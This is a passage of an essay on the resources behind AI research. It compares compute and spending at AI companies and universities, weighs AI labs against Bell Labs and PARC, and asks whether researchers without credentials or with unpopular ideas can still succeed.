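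The gap in computing power between companies and universities was already wide when Ahmed and his colleagues studied it. In 2021 the average company model for recognising images was 29 times larger than the average academic one, and Canada's national computing service could meet only about a fifth of academics' demand for GPUs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had the computing power of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that OpenAI may have had slightly more. Stanford's Marlowe, a large cluster for a university, had 248 H100s when it opened. Even at the low end of Epoch's range, DeepMind had about 4,000 times as much computing power as Marlowe, though some of it will have gone to serving customers.

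Governments have tried to help academics get computing power. An American task force proposed a national computing resource for them at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure also at $433 million in 2023, and at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the later rate, Anthropic would spend the resource's proposed annual budget in about four days.

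Companies spend most of their model development money on work other than the final training runs. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the estimated cost of the most expensive training run, which rose from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions in 2026. But Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final training of models it released. The rest went on trial runs, generating training data and other research. Two much smaller Chinese companies also spent most of their money on other work. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year, 23% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12% of it on final runs.

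Staff are also expensive. An older Epoch AI study estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing leading models, and electricity for only 2% to 6%. A university that got the chips would still need people who know how to use thousands of them together, and much of that knowledge has never been written down.

### Whether academics have adopted company habits

Houssard found that purely academic teams still formally publish a much larger share of their papers than companies do, even in a field that companies lead. The shares in the sample were 23.2% for academic teams, 14.3% for mixed teams and 4.7% for companies. These figures look low for a field that publishes mainly at conferences, so the database probably missed some publications. The order is still what one would expect, because formal publication helps an academic's career even in a minor journal, while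 a company researcher can leave a paper online as a preprint.

Houssard compared equal-sized samples of academic and company papers, and the academic papers covered a wider range of topics in every part of AI that the study examined. Papers with at least one company author also combined topics in more conventional ways.

The code showed a similar divide. The 100 most popular projects with a company author had an average of 29 main contributors, compared with 17 for the 100 most popular academic projects. Company projects had better instructions and used more programming languages, but academics maintained their code about as well and were sometimes quicker to answer problem reports.

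Houssard concludes that any convergence comes through the mixed teams, whose questions are closer to industry's, and that companies benefit more from it than academics do. That is plausible, but academics who already wanted to work on a company's questions may be the most likely to write papers with its staff.

By contrast, *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) found that academic and company papers about language processing grew more alike between 2000 and 2022 in the methods, tools and datasets they mentioned, particularly after technical changes such as the arrival of the transformer. Both studies can be right, since academics may use the same methods as companies while publishing more and choosing a wider range of questions. The 2026 study also covered only what companies published. After 2022 companies kept more of their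 important work secret, so their papers became a poorer guide to what they were doing.

### Comparing AI companies with Bell Labs

The essay *The Next Bell Labs* argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the most plausible places to build a modern equivalent of Bell Labs. They have large amounts of capital and control scarce computing power, much as AT&T controlled the telephone lines. AI is also useful in almost every science, so their researchers could follow a problem from chemistry to economics. The essay proposes reserving 15% of computing time for open-ended projects. But the laboratory it describes does not exist yet, and the essay acknowledges that Bell Labs and PARC were funded by their owners' revenue, while AI companies depend heavily on investors.

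DeepMind's AlphaFold is probably the best evidence that such a laboratory already exists. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for about 50 years. DeepMind spent several years on it with no obvious product in view, and two of its researchers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Google paid for this work with profits from its search engine. In August 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, which makes the parallel with AT&T closer.

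OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, reports that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. It has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, most of which its customers will have to pay for. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter and an operating loss. By Epoch AI's estimate, nearly 60 cents of every dollar of that revenue went on compute and infrastructure, which includes answering customers' requests. The Bell System spent less than three cents of every dollar on all its research and development, and regulators made sure it recovered the money.

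This affects how long researchers can wait for results. Bell Labs could take 30 years over the mobile telephone because no competitor was about to build one. OpenAI produced 19 notable models in 2025, an average of one every 19 days. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that its main plan is to use its models to build better models, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A researcher there could still start a ten-year project, but would have to justify giving it chips that might otherwise help the company within six months.

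Quartz blames the decline of the old company laboratories on the belief that every division must justify itself to shareholders through quick profits. Anthropic is fairly safe from that pressure because a special share lets its founders outvote ordinary shareholders on most matters. Competition from OpenAI and Google is likely to shorten its plans more than shareholders do.

AI companies choose their problems more like PARC than like Bell Labs, since they build programs that their own staff use to write code and run experiments. This gives researchers quick and honest feedback, but it also favours problems that AI researchers have themselves. The range of problems has been growing, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now work on mathematics. Quartz also mentions Claude for Life Sciences, a version of Anthropic's model for drug research. Neither company has anything like Bell Labs' chemists and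 metallurgists, who could help each other even though they used different methods.

The old laboratories shared more of their work than today's AI companies do. Companies released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the code used to train them, and only four with code that anyone may use. AT&T opened its patents because the 1956 settlement required it to, and no similar settlement covers the leading AI companies. Their staff do take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as the researchers who introduced the transformer did. Such moves are easier in California, where courts rarely enforce agreements not to join a competitor.

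The last comparison is how free researchers are to work on ideas their colleagues think are wrong. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* describes a 2020 study by Joel Klinger and two colleagues, who found that leading companies worked on a narrower set of methods than universities did. LeCun held an unpopular view at both kinds of company. AT&T supported his work on neural networks for eight years, then moved him to other projects. Meta employed him for 12 years. In the last few, he said publicly that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, while the company spent more and more on them. In 2025 Meta reorganised its AI research around a new group meant to catch up with OpenAI.

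Meta was at least as patient with LeCun as AT&T had been. But at both companies, one senior person's reputation protected the work, and the protection ended when the company's plans changed. Bell Labs was a better place than today's AI companies to work on a problem that might take decades, but it is less clear that it was better for work on an unpopular method.

### Researchers without the usual credentials

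It has become easier for people who can show good work on neural networks to join a leading laboratory without a doctorate. Aidan Gomez was an undergraduate at Toronto and an intern at Google when he helped write the transformer paper. Alec Radford had only a bachelor's degree when he became the main author of OpenAI's first GPT paper. In a 2023 Wired article by Levy, he compared joining OpenAI to starting graduate school. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has no degree, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him in 2021 under the title *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*.

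Meta went further in 2025, when it put Alexandr Wang in charge of its new AI group. Wang had left MIT without a degree to found Scale AI, which supplies labelled training data. Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI as part of the arrangement.

Each of them had public work that an employer could judge. Radford had published a well-known method for generating images, and Olah had written clear explanations of neural networks on his own website. Judging people by such work suited a young field in which free software let beginners do real research at home. There are no good figures on how common these careers are, and published profiles leave out applicants who had good websites but never got a reply.

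Gilliam points out in *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs* that Edison also hired people without scientific training. But most of Edison's staff carried out experiments he had planned, while Radford and Olah chose much of their own research. All four recent examples were outsiders only in their credentials, because they worked on the method that every large AI company was already using.

### Whether an unpopular idea could survive today

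An unpopular idea is cheaper to try than it has ever been. Denain and Wu's method for estimating training costs shows how much cheaper. They assume a chip that can do 989 trillion operations a second, that training uses somewhere around a quarter of this, and that an hour on the chip costs $1.50 to $3. AlexNet's training took about three times 724 million multiplications per image, each with an addition, so on one rented chip the whole run would take

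$$\frac{2 \times 3 \times 724{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}200{,}000 \times 90}{989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.25 \times 3{,}600} \approx 0.53 \text{ hours},$$

and cost about a dollar. A small, old network would use the chip less efficiently, but even ten dollars is not much for the result that converted computer vision. The transformer paper gives $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations for its larger network, which comes to about 26 hours, or roughly $50. Anyone with a credit card could now afford the experiments that introduced both ideas, if they knew which experiments to run.

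Persuading other people would cost far more. In 2012 Krizhevsky was able to train the best image recognition program on two gaming cards because his rivals had not spent much on computing either. Someone with a new kind of language model today has to compete with programs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent well over $100 million in a year, even though they were following methods that others had largely worked out. Someone with a new kind of model would have to work out their own. If its advantage appeared only at large scale, as it did with neural networks, a small test would make it look worse than the transformer.

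A university group can study the internals of a model with open weights, or retrain it for a new purpose, at little cost. Among the notable models of 2025, the second most common kind of release was downloadable weights with no restrictions on use. Answer.AI, a small laboratory that began with $10 million, works mainly on getting more out of existing models. Gilliam notes that its founders kept enough votes to stop investors from overruling them. But all these projects start from a model that somebody else trained in the usual way, so open weights are much less useful to a researcher who thinks that way is wrong.

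Investors have been surprisingly willing to fund research with no product. Periodic Labs raised more than $300 million and hired over 20 researchers from OpenAI, Meta and Google, according to Quartz. It is building AI systems that run physical experiments, for example to look for new materials. The company chose an ambitious problem but not an unpopular method, and its founders had held senior positions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

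LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, is a better test. It is trying to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves rather than mainly predict text, and it raised about $1 billion in March 2026. So a minority view can attract far more money than it could in 2004. But LeCun already had a Turing Award when he raised it, and he had been right once before about an idea that most of the field rejected. An unknown 30-year-old with the same opinions would probably have raised less than $1 million.

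Llion Jones, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer and co-founded Sakana AI, told a conference in October 2025 that he was "absolutely sick" of transformers. He thinks the amount of money and talent in the field has made research narrower, because people who fear that a competitor will publish first choose safe projects. He remembers the original work as growing out of lunchtime conversations and a good deal of freedom. He may remember that period too favorably, but as one of the transformer's inventors he has less reason than most to complain that it gets too much attention.

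Universities would be the natural place for everyone else, and they hired more new AI PhDs in 2024 than in any other year since at least 2010, but their funding is less secure. Quartz reports that the federal government's share of US spending on basic research fell from 52% in 2012 to 41% in 2023, while business's share rose from 21% to 35%. The Trump administration's 2026 budget would have cut the National Science Foundation by about half, but Congress preserved most of the agency's funding.

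Small amounts of money kept neural network research going. Hinton's CIFAR programme had about $500,000 a year. At $2 an hour per chip, that would now rent enough computing for roughly 70% of the training of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. A similar group could do a great deal with that budget today, but it might have more trouble finding a funder who would commit the money for five years, as CIFAR did, and expect no product.
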